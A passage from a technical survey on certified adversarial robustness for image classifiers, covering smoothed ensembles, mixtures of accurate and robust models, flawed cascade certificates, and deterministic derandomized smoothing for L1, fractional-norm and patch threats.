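Two further methods reduce the computation. The first is the stepwise sampling that Voráček later improved on. It tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 noisy copies, and stops as soon as a lower bound on $p_A$ certifies the chosen radius or an upper bound shows that it cannot be certified. The second, called K-consensus, queries the networks in a fixed order on each noisy copy and skips the rest if the first $K$ agree. With ten networks on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, $K = 2$ kept 81% of the gain in ACR and made certification 3.25 times as fast, while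 $K = 5$ kept the whole gain and made it 1.6 times as fast.

K-consensus doesn't weaken the certificate, because its stopping rule acts on each noisy copy separately, which makes the rule part of the base classifier being smoothed.

Together, the two techniques made certification of an ensemble 67 times as fast at radius 0.25 and 12 times as fast at radius 1.5. Certifying an ensemble with them can take less compute than certifying a single network with the standard procedure. This comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because adaptive sampling also speeds up certification of a single network, by a factor of up to 33. Unlike K-consensus, adaptive sampling requires a radius fixed in advance.

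### Training for diverse gradients

Since the correlation $\zeta$ limits what averaging can achieve, the natural next step is to train the networks so that they respond differently to the same noise. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, start from a condition on gradients. Let $G$ be the average lead of the correct class over a rival at $x$, and let $\beta$ bound how fast the gradient of each class score can change. A lead is the difference of two scores, so a perturbation of length $r$ lowers it by at most $r\|\nabla G\|_2 + \beta r^2$. The ensemble keeps its prediction within $r$ if, for every rival,

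$$\|\nabla G(x)\|_2 \le \frac{G(x)}{r} - \beta r.$$

Conversely, any ensemble whose prediction stays correct within radius $r$ satisfies the same inequality with a plus sign before $\beta r$. Large margins raise the right-hand side, and diverse gradients lower the left-hand side because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

Suppose two networks each lead by 0.4, with gradients of length 1.2, and $\beta = 0.5$. If the gradients coincide, the condition guarantees a radius of 0.30. If they are perpendicular, the average gradient has length 0.85 and the radius rises to 0.38.

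To a first approximation, gradient diversity and variance reduction are the same effect. Near $x$, noise $\varepsilon$ changes a network's lead by the dot product of the lead's gradient with $\varepsilon$, so the correlation between two networks' changes is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. For $k$ gradients of equal length with pairwise cosine $\zeta$, averaging multiplies both the squared gradient length and the variance by $(1+(k-1)\zeta)/k$.

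Ten copies of one network with a short gradient satisfy the condition with no diversity at all, so Yang and colleagues go too far in describing diverse gradients and large margins as sufficient and necessary for a robust ensemble. The condition also becomes coarse at large radii, as they acknowledge. For Gaussian averages of scores between 0 and 1, an argument like the one for slopes gives $\beta \le 0.48/\sigma^2$. With that value, the condition cannot hold beyond $1.44\sigma$, even with a margin of 1 and a zero gradient. The condition suggests a training method, but the certificates still come from the probit radius of the smoothed ensemble.

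Diversity-regularized training (DRT) adds one term to the loss to encourage diverse gradients and another to encourage large margins. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, a single network had a certified accuracy of 21.9%, a plain ensemble of three had 24.2%, and a DRT ensemble of three had 30.3%, so most of the gain came from the training rather than from averaging. At radius 2.0, DRT reached 20.3%, compared with 16.0% for the best earlier result.

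Yang and colleagues call DRT's training overhead negligible. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), which proposes a rival method that averages several output heads, argues otherwise. DRT starts from networks already trained for, say, 150 epochs and fine-tunes them for another 150, each of which takes much more computation. DRT also needs more memory because its diversity term involves gradients with respect to the input.

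*CEAR* (2026) trains smoothed ensembles with and without a component called VGA. In one comparison, certified accuracy beyond radius 2.0 fell rapidly towards zero for the ensemble without VGA but stayed at about 25% for the ensemble with it. The paper attributes the difference to greater diversity among the ensemble's members, with fewer of them failing on the same noisy copies.

### When an ensemble is more or less robust than its members

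A Lipschitz constant records how fast a score can change but not in which direction, so it cannot show that two networks' weaknesses cancel. Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, replace the constant with a set $S$ that contains every gradient of the score. The most that a perturbation $\delta$ can raise the score is then

$$\rho_S(\delta) = \sup_{c \in S}\; c^\top \delta,$$

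and they call such a function S-Lipschitz. To certify a prediction of A against a rival B, let $S$ contain all gradients of B's score minus A's. If A leads by $m$ at $x$, it stays ahead for every $\delta$ with $\rho_S(\delta) < m$. When $S$ is a ball of radius $L$, this condition is $L\|\delta\|_2 < m$, the usual Lipschitz certificate. A smaller set gives a larger safe region, which need not be a ball or even symmetric about $x$.

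One of their examples has a single input, $x$. Up to $x = 3$, A scores $0.1x + 0.7$ and B scores $0.3x + 0.1$. Beyond 3, both slopes increase by 1. At $x = 2$, A leads by 0.2. The separate Lipschitz constants are 1.1 and 1.3, which certify a radius of only $0.2/2.4 \approx 0.083$. But A's lead shrinks at a constant rate of 0.2 as $x$ increases, because both slopes increase by the same amount at 3. Using the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores therefore raises the certified radius to $0.2/0.2 = 1$. Recording the direction of the change also shows that every move to the left is safe.

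The lead and gradient set of a weighted average of networks are weighted averages of the members' leads and gradient sets. The table gives an example with two linear models. Each model's lead changes at a rate of 2 in its steepest direction, and a negative lead means that the model predicts B.

| Leads of A | Directions in which A's lead falls fastest | Radius of model 1 | Radius of model 2 | Radius of their average |
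|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | The same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | Perpendicular | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | Opposite | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 and −0.98 | The same | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.005 |

In the third row, one model gains whatever the other loses, so the average keeps its lead of 1 under every perturbation. It certifies perturbations that neither model certifies alone. In the last row, both models are robust but predict different answers. Their average predicts A with a lead of 0.01 and certifies almost nothing.

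That failure requires the members to disagree. If all members predict A, any perturbation that they all certify leaves every member's lead non-negative, so the average lead is non-negative too. The ensemble's region then contains the intersection of the members' regions. Petrov and colleagues also find that the gain from ensembling is largest when the members are not robust and shrinks as they improve, the same pattern as in the ACR table above.

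A deterministic certificate of this kind requires a set that provably contains all the gradients of a deep network, which is at least as hard to find as a bound on $L$. Smoothing guarantees only that each probit's gradients lie in a ball of radius $1/\sigma$. Without further measurements, no direction can be certified as safer than any other, and the S-Lipschitz certificate reduces to the ordinary Lipschitz certificate.

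The ensemble's weights can also matter. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) chooses them to maximize a deterministic lower bound on the margin. Its ensembles of three to five models had lower ordinary and verified error than a single model. When five models had the same architecture and similar robustness, the best weights were all close to one-fifth, so the method improved little on a plain average.

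### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

An ensemble can also combine networks with different strengths. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) mixes an accurate model $g$ that has no guarantee with a robust model $h$. Both models output scores between 0 and 1, and the mixture predicts with $(1-w)g + wh$, where the weight $w$ on the robust model is at least one half.

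The certificate assumes the worst about $g$. At a perturbed input, $g$ may favour a rival class by the full amount of 1, which costs the mixture $1-w$. The robust model makes up for this if its own lead is at least

$$\mu = \frac{1-w}{w}$$

throughout the ball. At $w = 0.8$, the required lead is 0.25. If $h$ has margin $m$ and its top two scores have Lipschitz constants $L_A$ and $L_B$, the mixture is safe against that rival within

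$$R = \frac{m-\mu}{L_A+L_B}.$$

This certificate is deterministic if the constants are proven and $h$ needs no sampling.

For a smoothed $h$ with top probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, Bai and colleagues print a probit version:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(w\,p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(w\,p_B + 1 - w)\Big).$$

The formula is valid but loses much of the available radius. Its proof squeezes the scores of $h$ into a narrower range and then applies the probit lemma as though they could still take any value from 0 to 1. As a result, no radius can exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(w)$, which is $0.84\sigma$ at $w = 0.8$, however certain $h$ is. Applying the lemma to the original scores avoids this. At distance $R$, A's smoothed score is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - R/\sigma)$ and its rival's is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + R/\sigma)$, so we can take the largest $R$ at which these differ by at least $\mu$.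 With two classes, this gives

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1+\mu}{2}\Big)\right).$$

The table compares the radii for two classes at $w = 0.8$, with exact probabilities. Bai and colleagues use the larger of the two Lipschitz constants for smoothed scores, which is twice as large as necessary.

| $p_A$ | Robust model alone | Linear, their constant | Linear, halved constant | Printed probit formula | Probit lemma applied directly |
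|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 0.16σ | 0.31σ | 0.25σ | 0.36σ |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 0.41σ | 0.81σ | 0.71σ | 1.33σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 0.46σ | 0.91σ | 0.81σ | 2.01σ |

Applying the lemma directly reduces the certified radius by a fixed $0.32\sigma$ to account for the unreliable model. The printed formula reduces it by $1.5\sigma$ at a probability of 0.99 and gives a smaller radius than even the linear bound with the correct constant.

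This affects Bai and colleagues' conclusion from their CIFAR-10 experiment. They mixed a network with 97.25% clean accuracy with a smoothed classifier, and chose $w$ so that the mixture had the same clean accuracy as another smoothed classifier with less noise. The mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones under the Lipschitz formula, but the ordinary smoothed classifier certified more under the probit formula. They suggest that smoothed classifiers suit mixing poorly because their correct predictions have low confidence under attack. But some of the deficit must come from the formula, and recomputing the radii from the same scores would show how much. The certification curves are also approximate, because they use averages over 10,000 noisy copies and the paper describes no correction for sampling error.

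In tests against attacks, where $h$ was an adversarially trained network without a certificate, mixing halved its error on clean images and kept about 80% of its accuracy under attack. The robust model's confidence explains both results. Its average lead was 0.77 on attacked images that it classified correctly, which was enough to outweigh the accurate model. Its lead was only 0.43 on clean images that it misclassified, so the accurate model could often correct it.

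*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) tests mixtures against stronger and adaptive attacks. *MixedNUTS* (2024) applies a nonlinear function to the raw scores before mixing, without further training. On CIFAR-10 it reports 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% under attack, compared with 95.23% and 68.06% for an earlier mixture that needs an additional mixing network.

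### Why cascades give false certificates

A program can also choose one model for each input instead of averaging them. A cascade runs several certified models in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate at the required radius. If no answer does, it returns the last model's answer without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that cascading is unsafe, even though some model has certified every answer that the cascade reports as certified.

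Two models that classify points on a line are enough to show the problem. The first predicts A to the left of 0 and B to the right, and the second predicts A everywhere. The required radius is 1.

- At $x = 0.5$, the first model is too close to its boundary for a certificate. The second certifies A, so the cascade reports A as certified within distance 1.
- At $x = 1.2$, only 0.7 away, the first model certifies B, so the cascade returns B.

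Both models' certificates are correct, but the second model's certificate doesn't apply to the cascade, which may switch to the first model inside the ball. Choosing a simplex map separately for each input, as LVM-RS does, fails similarly because the map may change inside the ball.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack from the proof. For each model that disagrees with the cascade's answer at $x$, they search the ball for a point where that model has a certificate and no earlier model does. A model that agrees at $x$ cannot give a different certified answer nearby, because its certificate there would also cover $x$. The last model is an exception, since the cascade uses its answer even without a certificate.

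They ran the attack on published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the worst cases, it succeeded on 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified, and it reduced accuracy to 11% for a cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97%. The cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single member, so combining the models reduced robustness.

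Voting is a sound alternative. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that a majority vote cannot change while more than half of the members provably keep the same answer. If three models certify class A at radii 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their vote holds up to 0.5. The true radius may be much larger, because if each model is vulnerable in a different direction, the other two could outvote it even where none has a certificate. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies smoothed votes with PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of a weighted collection of classifiers on new data.

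Taking the best of several certificates is also sound if they all concern the same classifier, because each certificate is valid for that classifier. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) computes several radii from the same estimated class scores of one smoothed model and keeps the largest, which adds negligible computation.

### Certifying the selector as well

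A program that switches between models can have a valid certificate if the switch itself is robust. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, build such a program, called ACES, from a smoothed selector, a smoothed classifier and an ordinary accurate network. For each noisy copy, the selector checks whether the entropy of the smoothed classifier's base network, a measure of its uncertainty, is below a threshold. The majority over the noise decides which model answers:

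1. If the selector certifiably chooses the smoothed classifier, ACES returns that classifier's answer with the smaller of the two certified radii.
2. If it certifiably chooses the accurate network, ACES returns that network's answer with radius zero.
3. If neither choice is certain, ACES returns an answer only when the two models agree.

Neither the choice of model nor the answer can change within the smaller radius. Each of the two tests uses a failure probability of $\alpha/2$, which limits the total to $\alpha$. The accurate network runs only once per image, so even a large one adds little computation.

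On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, raising the entropy threshold sends more images to the smoothed classifier.

| Entropy threshold | Accuracy on clean images | ACR | Certified accuracy, r = 0.25 | Certified accuracy, r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 0.530 | 33.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 0.682 | 43.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 0.744 | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 0.800 | 51.6% | 42.2% |

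At a threshold of 0.1, ACES loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy and keeps two-thirds of the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at radius 1.0. But it certifies only 33.6% of images even at radius 0.25, so more than half of its correct answers on clean images have no useful guarantee. Horváth and colleagues report that at the same ACR, ACES had up to 15.8 points more clean accuracy than a single smoothed network.

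*Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses certified selection to choose the noise level instead of the model. A slightly wrong noise level usually still gives a nonzero radius, so the selector is trained on soft labels that give partial credit to several levels. Its loss also includes a consistency term that enlarges the selector's certified radius. The stronger version of this term targets larger radii but can over-regularize the selector, while the weaker version targets only the radius required for the certificate and may leave the selector too unstable.

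## Derandomized smoothing and deterministic certificates

A smoothing certificate has a failure probability only because it relies on average scores estimated from random samples. Computing those averages exactly would make the certificate deterministic, like a Lipschitz network's, without constraining the weights. It would also remove the limit that sampling error puts on the certified radius.

The average is hard to compute deterministically because it is an integral over every coordinate of the noise, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. The standard numerical method is to evaluate the function on a grid, but even a grid with only two points per coordinate has $2^{3072}$ points, or about $10^{925}$. The result would still be an approximation, because the base classifier's answers can vary arbitrarily between grid points.

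Exact smoothing therefore needs either noise with few enough outcomes for a program to try them all, or a base model simple enough for the program to calculate how its scores are distributed.

### Splitting each coordinate at a random threshold

Levine and Feizi found noise of the first kind in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*. It certifies perturbations by their L1 norm $\|\delta\|_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. Instead of adding a random number to each pixel value, their method, splitting noise, discards part of the information in it. Suppose that all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and fix a parameter $\lambda \ge 1/2$. For each coordinate $x_i$:

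1. Draw a threshold $s_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$.
2. If $s_i$ is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals. Replace $x_i$ with the midpoint of the interval that contains it.
3. If $s_i$ is 1 or more, replace $x_i$ with 1/2, whatever its value was.

When $\lambda < 1/2$, the thresholds repeat every $2\lambda$ and divide the range into more pieces. We denote the noisy copy by $\tilde x$, the base score of one class by $h$, and the smoothed score by $\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}[h(\tilde x)]$.

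To bound the slope of $\bar h$, take two inputs $x$ and $x' = x + \delta$ and apply the same thresholds to both. Their noisy copies agree in coordinate $i$ unless $s_i$ falls between $x_i$ and $x'_i$, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$. The chance that they disagree anywhere is at most the sum of these probabilities (the union bound):

$$P(\tilde x \ne \tilde x') \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} \;=\; \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

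If the two noisy copies are identical, the base classifier gives them the same score. If they differ, two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Therefore

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda},$$

so the smoothed score has Lipschitz constant $1/(2\lambda)$ in the L1 norm. The gap between two classes closes at no more than twice that rate, and the certified radius is

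$$R = \lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

This radius is linear and cannot exceed $\lambda$. For every $\lambda$, some base classifier attains the Lipschitz constant, so no smaller constant holds in general. However, Levine and Feizi give a choice of thresholds for which the radius is not tight.

### One random offset for the whole image

The thresholds need not be independent, because the proof uses only the distribution of each one and a union bound, which holds under any dependence. All 3,072 thresholds can therefore come from a single random number.

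Adding independent uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ to every coordinate also gives a Lipschitz constant of $1/(2\lambda)$, but this bound can fail if the coordinates share the same noise. Levine and Feizi give an example with two coordinates and $\lambda = 1/2$, where the constant should be 1. The base score is 1 if the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Adding the same random number to both coordinates leaves their difference unchanged, so the average score is 1 at $(0.8, 0.2)$ and 0 at $(0.6, 0.4)$, although these points are only 0.4 apart in $\ell_1$ distance. With splitting noise and one shared threshold, the noisy copies of the two points differ only when the threshold lands between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, so the averages differ by at most 0.4, as the constant requires.

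The single random number must also have few possible values. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are multiples of $1/q$ with $q = 255$, so it is enough to place thresholds halfway between neighbouring levels. The number of halfway points between two levels is proportional to their distance, and the proof goes through unchanged if $2\lambda$ is a multiple of $1/q$. Before training, the designer picks a fixed offset $v_i$ for every coordinate. The thresholds are then

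$$s_i = (s + v_i) \bmod 2\lambda,$$

where $s$ takes $2\lambda q$ equally likely values. Running the base classifier once for each value gives the exact average. Independent thresholds would have required $(2\lambda q)^d$ runs for an image with $d$ coordinates.

At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, $2\lambda$ is about 12.1, so the sum has 3,091 terms. That is more than the single forward pass a Lipschitz network needs, but far fewer than the 100,000 samples ordinary smoothing uses.

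When $2\lambda = 5/4$, an image with one pixel and five possible levels (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1) is small enough to show the whole calculation. The table gives the noisy value that each of the five thresholds produces from three of these levels.

| Threshold | Pixel at 1 | Pixel at 3/4 | Pixel at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 3/8 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 5/8 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.3125 |
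| 7/8 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 9/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving the pixel by one level changes one noisy value in five. If the base classifier outputs "bright" when the noisy value exceeds 1/2 and "dark" otherwise, the average score for "bright" is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at the three levels. For the pixel at 1, the margin is 0.6 and the certified radius is $0.625 \times 0.6 = 0.375$. This radius covers a change of one level, which leaves the prediction at "bright", but not a change of two levels, which makes it "dark".

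The offsets $v_i$ matter when $\lambda$ is large. If they were all equal, every threshold would be the same, and at $2\lambda = 12.1$ about 92% of the noisy copies would be uniformly grey. With different offsets, about 8% of the coordinates carry information in every copy. The choice of offsets makes little difference beyond that, as the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 differed by at most 0.65 percentage points across three random seeds. The offsets need not be secret, because the certificate concerns a fixed function and holds even against an attacker who knows that function completely.

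The guarantee covers only images whose values are multiples of 1/255. A program that receives arbitrary real numbers could first round them to the nearest multiple. If the clean image already has such values, rounding at most doubles the L1 norm of a perturbation, so half the certified radius would remain valid.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Levine and Feizi compared their method with smoothing by independent uniform noise, which had given the best L1 certificates until then, using 100,000 samples for the older method. They trained each model once with noise alone and once with stability training, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs on the noisy and clean versions of an image. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best of 15 noise levels.

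| Method | L1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, sampled | 70.54% | 58.43% | 43.16% | 25.98% | 17.12% |
| Uniform noise, sampled, stability training | 71.09% | 60.36% | 47.08% | 38.55% | 27.12% |
| Splitting noise, exact | 72.25% | 63.07% | 51.33% | 42.66% | 33.64% |
| Splitting noise, exact, stability training | 71.23% | 61.04% | 49.39% | 42.67% | 36.46% |

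The exact method leads at every radius, by about 1 point at 0.5 and about 9 points at 4.0. At the highest noise level, it certified an image in 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampling.

Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds and ordinary sampling. At medium noise levels this version did no better than uniform noise, so the derandomized method's gain there came from computing the averages exactly. Exact computation removes the sampling error and also allows the certificate to use the runner-up's true score, whereas the sampled methods used the one-class form.

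At high noise levels, most of the gain came from the noise itself. Uniform noise produces a wide range of values that could have come from any pixel level, and the network has to learn to ignore all of them, whereas splitting noise produces only one such value, 1/2. A denoising network placed in front of the classifier did not eliminate this gap.

On 500 ImageNet images, exact splitting noise certified more than uniform noise at all three noise levels tested. Exactness accounted for less of this advantage than it did on CIFAR-10, and stability training lowered clean accuracy at high noise.

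### Distances that punish many small changes

With a fixed spacing between thresholds, the chance of separating two values grows in proportion to their distance $z$ until it reaches 1. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, randomize the spacing as well. Write $\Lambda$ for the spacing, previously $2\lambda$. A threshold then separates two values with probability

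$$P_{\text{split}}(z) = P(\Lambda \le z) + z\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,;\,\Lambda > z\right],$$

where the second term averages $1/\Lambda$ over the spacings larger than $z$. This is a mixture of curves that rise in a straight line and then go flat, so it is concave, which means that it rises ever more slowly. A suitable distribution of $\Lambda$ can produce any smooth concave increasing function $g$ with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) \le 1$. The distribution has density $-z\,g''(z)$ on spacings below 1, probability $g'(1)$ at a spacing of exactly 1, and the remaining $1 - g(1)$ at infinity, where the coordinate carries no information. By the same union bound, the smoothed score changes by at most $\sum_i g(|\delta_i|)$.

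The application is to fractional distances, which use a power $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

These distances give small changes relatively more weight. With $p = 1/2$, changing a value by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the sum, while changing it by 1 adds 1. Within a radius of 40, an attacker can change six values completely, or 63 values by 0.01 each. To certify such a radius, Levine and Feizi set $g(z) = z^p/\alpha$ with $\alpha \ge 1$. The smoothed score then changes by at most $1/\alpha$ for each unit of $\sum_i|\delta_i|^p$. A larger $\alpha$ lowers this bound and leaves more of the image blank. At $\alpha = 18$, each coordinate has a 17 in 18 chance of carrying no information.

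Making this deterministic is harder than before because the different spacings have unequal probabilities, so there is no list of equally likely outcomes to pair up across coordinates. Using one spacing for the whole image and averaging over spacings is valid but performed poorly. Levine and Feizi instead restrict the probabilities to multiples of $1/B$ for a chosen number of evaluations $B$. An integer program finds the distribution whose $P_{\text{split}}$ comes closest to $g$ without exceeding it anywhere. This approximation loses some information about the image, but the certificate remains valid because the proof only needs $P_{\text{split}} \le g$. Their experiments used $B = 1000\alpha$, which was at most 18,000.

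The baseline in the next table converts L1 certificates into fractional ones using standard inequalities between the distances. Each entry is the better result from training with and without the stability penalty.

| Certificate on CIFAR-10, p = 1/2 | Radius 10 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from L1 | 42.69% | 28.70% | 16.20% | 6.98% |
| Random spacing | 56.74% | 42.26% | 29.01% | 16.28% |

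The sharp fall at 80 occurs because the method cannot certify a radius above 81. With a margin of at most 1 and a constant of $1/18$, it can certify perturbations only up to $\sum_i|\delta_i|^{1/2} = 9$, which corresponds to a radius of $9^2 = 81$. On ImageNet, one model certified many images to a radius near 80 while keeping clean accuracy above 50%. The practical need for these certificates is less clear. Levine and Feizi acknowledge that nobody has yet attacked a classifier with perturbations of this kind.

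As $p$ approaches 0, the sum counts the changed coordinates. Splitting noise then either shows a value in full or blanks it out. This is a deterministic form of an earlier smoothing method called randomized ablation. The deterministic version certified somewhat less than the sampled original but ran much faster.

### Bands and blocks against patches

Attacks such as putting a sticker on a stop sign are usually modeled as patch attacks, which can arbitrarily change the pixels in one $m \times m$ square anywhere in the image. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) give the base classifier one vertical band of the image, $s$ pixels wide, with all pixels outside it blank. They repeat this for each of the $w$ positions of the band and count the votes for each class.

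A patch overlaps exactly $m + s - 1$ of the bands, wherever it lies. It can take at most that many votes from the winner and add at most that many to a rival. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner leads every rival by at least

$$2(m + s - 1)$$

votes, plus one more vote against a rival that would win a tie. As with splitting noise, the proof counts the noisy copies that an attack can change and allows the worst for each of them.

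On CIFAR-10, images are 32 pixels wide and the best band width was 4. A 5 by 5 patch touches 8 of the 32 bands, so the winner needs a lead of 16 or 17 votes. Suppose "ship" wins on 17 bands and the other 15 show only water and sky. If the base classifier must output a class for every band and outputs "airplane" on all 15, the lead is only 2. If it can abstain on those bands, the lead is 17 and the prediction is safe. Levine and Feizi count a vote for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so a band can vote for no class or for several. Because the votes are counted exactly, allowing this does not require dividing estimation error among the classes.

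The table compares the method with Chiang and colleagues' method, which passes intervals of possible pixel values through the network. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Data set and patch | Interval bounds | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.44% (96.54%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.58% (83.82%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | – | 13.9% (44.6%) |

To measure the effect of exact counting alone, Levine and Feizi also sampled the band positions at random and used the usual confidence bounds. On CIFAR-10 validation images, this lowered certified accuracy from 57.36% to 50.38%, with one vote per band in both cases. Letting the classifier abstain made almost no further difference on CIFAR-10 but raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.20% to 53.22%, probably because many bands of a handwritten digit are completely black.

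They also tried square blocks instead of bands. An $s \times s$ block has one possible position per pixel and overlaps the patch in $(m+s-1)^2$ of them. Bands did better on both small data sets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10.

The same votes can certify an image against patches of any size. With bands 4 pixels wide, a lead of 16 covers patches of 5 by 5 and a lead of 24 covers 9 by 9. By contrast, *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a rival defence, PatchGuard, as brittle because it certifies more images for the patch size its designer chose but none for slightly larger patches. The 2021 paper uses vision transformers as the base classifier for derandomized smoothing. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this change substantially improved certified accuracy and reduced the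 computation needed for inference, the main drawback of the 2020 method on ImageNet.

The certificate does not cover attacks that spread over the whole image, because they reach every band. When Levine and Feizi changed every pixel of their test images slightly, their smoothed classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Why splitting noise does not reach L2

The squared L2 norm is also a sum over coordinates, $\sum_i \delta_i^2$, so one might hope to choose $g(z) = Cz^2$ for some constant $C$. This function is convex, and no random threshold can follow it. Cut a distance $z$ into $n$ equal pieces. A threshold separates the two ends only if it separates the ends of at least one piece, so the probability is at most

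$$n \cdot C\Big(\frac{z}{n}\Big)^2 = \frac{Cz^2}{n}.$$

Since this holds for every $n$, the probability is zero, and every noisy copy would be blank.

Quantized images leave a small loophole, because no piece can be shorter than 1/255. Every pixel that changes at all changes by at least that much, which gives

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le 255\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

An L1 radius of 4 therefore gives a deterministic L2 radius of $\sqrt{4/255}$, or 0.125, whatever the size of the image. The best exact model in the L1 results certifies 36% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius. The original form of Gaussian smoothing certifies 61% at twice that radius, so the conversion shows that deterministic L2 certificates are possible but is not of much use.

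*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* discusses a concurrent hybrid method by Kao, Ko and Lu (2020). They bound the Lipschitz constant of a network's first several layers and smooth only the low-dimensional features those layers output. They split the network as SPLITZ does, but their purpose is to make the integral small enough to compute. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of features, and Kao and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Levine and Feizi still listed deterministic L2 certification at that scale as an open problem in March 2022.

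### Exact Gaussian averages for decision stumps

The average over Gaussian noise can be computed exactly if the base model is simple enough. Linear classifiers have a one-line formula, and researchers have derived exact smoothing for nearest-neighbour classifiers as a defence against corrupted training data. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) extends exact smoothing to stump ensembles, which people use in practice on tables of medical and financial data. A decision stump compares one feature with one threshold and returns one of two scores. The ensemble averages the scores of many stumps and predicts class 1 if the average exceeds one half.

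Stumps that use the same feature depend on the same noise, so Horváth and colleagues first merge them into a single step function of that feature. The noise is independent across features, so the outputs of the merged functions are independent too, and the next step is to compute the distribution of their sum. Listing every combination of outputs would take exponential time, but many combinations have the same total once all stump scores are rounded to multiples of 1/100. Dynamic programming can therefore go through the features one by one and store only the probability of each possible total.

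In this example, there are three features with one stump each, scores are 0 or 1, and $\sigma = 1$. The input lies on the class 1 side of all three thresholds, at distances of 1, 1 and 0.5, so the stumps vote for class 1 with probabilities 0.841, 0.841 and 0.691. The table builds up the distribution of the number of votes for class 1.

| Votes for class 1 | After feature 1 | After feature 2 | After feature 3 |
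|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.267 | 0.100 |
| 2 | – | 0.708 | 0.403 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.489 |

For example, the 0.403 is the chance of two earlier votes and then a miss ($0.708 \times 0.309$) plus the chance of one earlier vote and then a hit ($0.267 \times 0.691$). Class 1 needs at least two votes, so it wins with probability 0.892. The probit radius is 1.24, and it holds with certainty. Rounding the scores does not weaken this guarantee, because the certified model uses the rounded scores.

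On the task of distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s, the best earlier method for stumps certified 23.0% of the images at L2 radius 0.8. Exact smoothing certified 89.6% and raised clean accuracy from 86.3% to 96.3%. Part of the improvement probably comes from training, since Horváth and colleagues fit each stump to the exact noise distribution. They search numerically for a good threshold and then compute the two scores from a formula. An ensemble of more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds to certify about 2,000 images.

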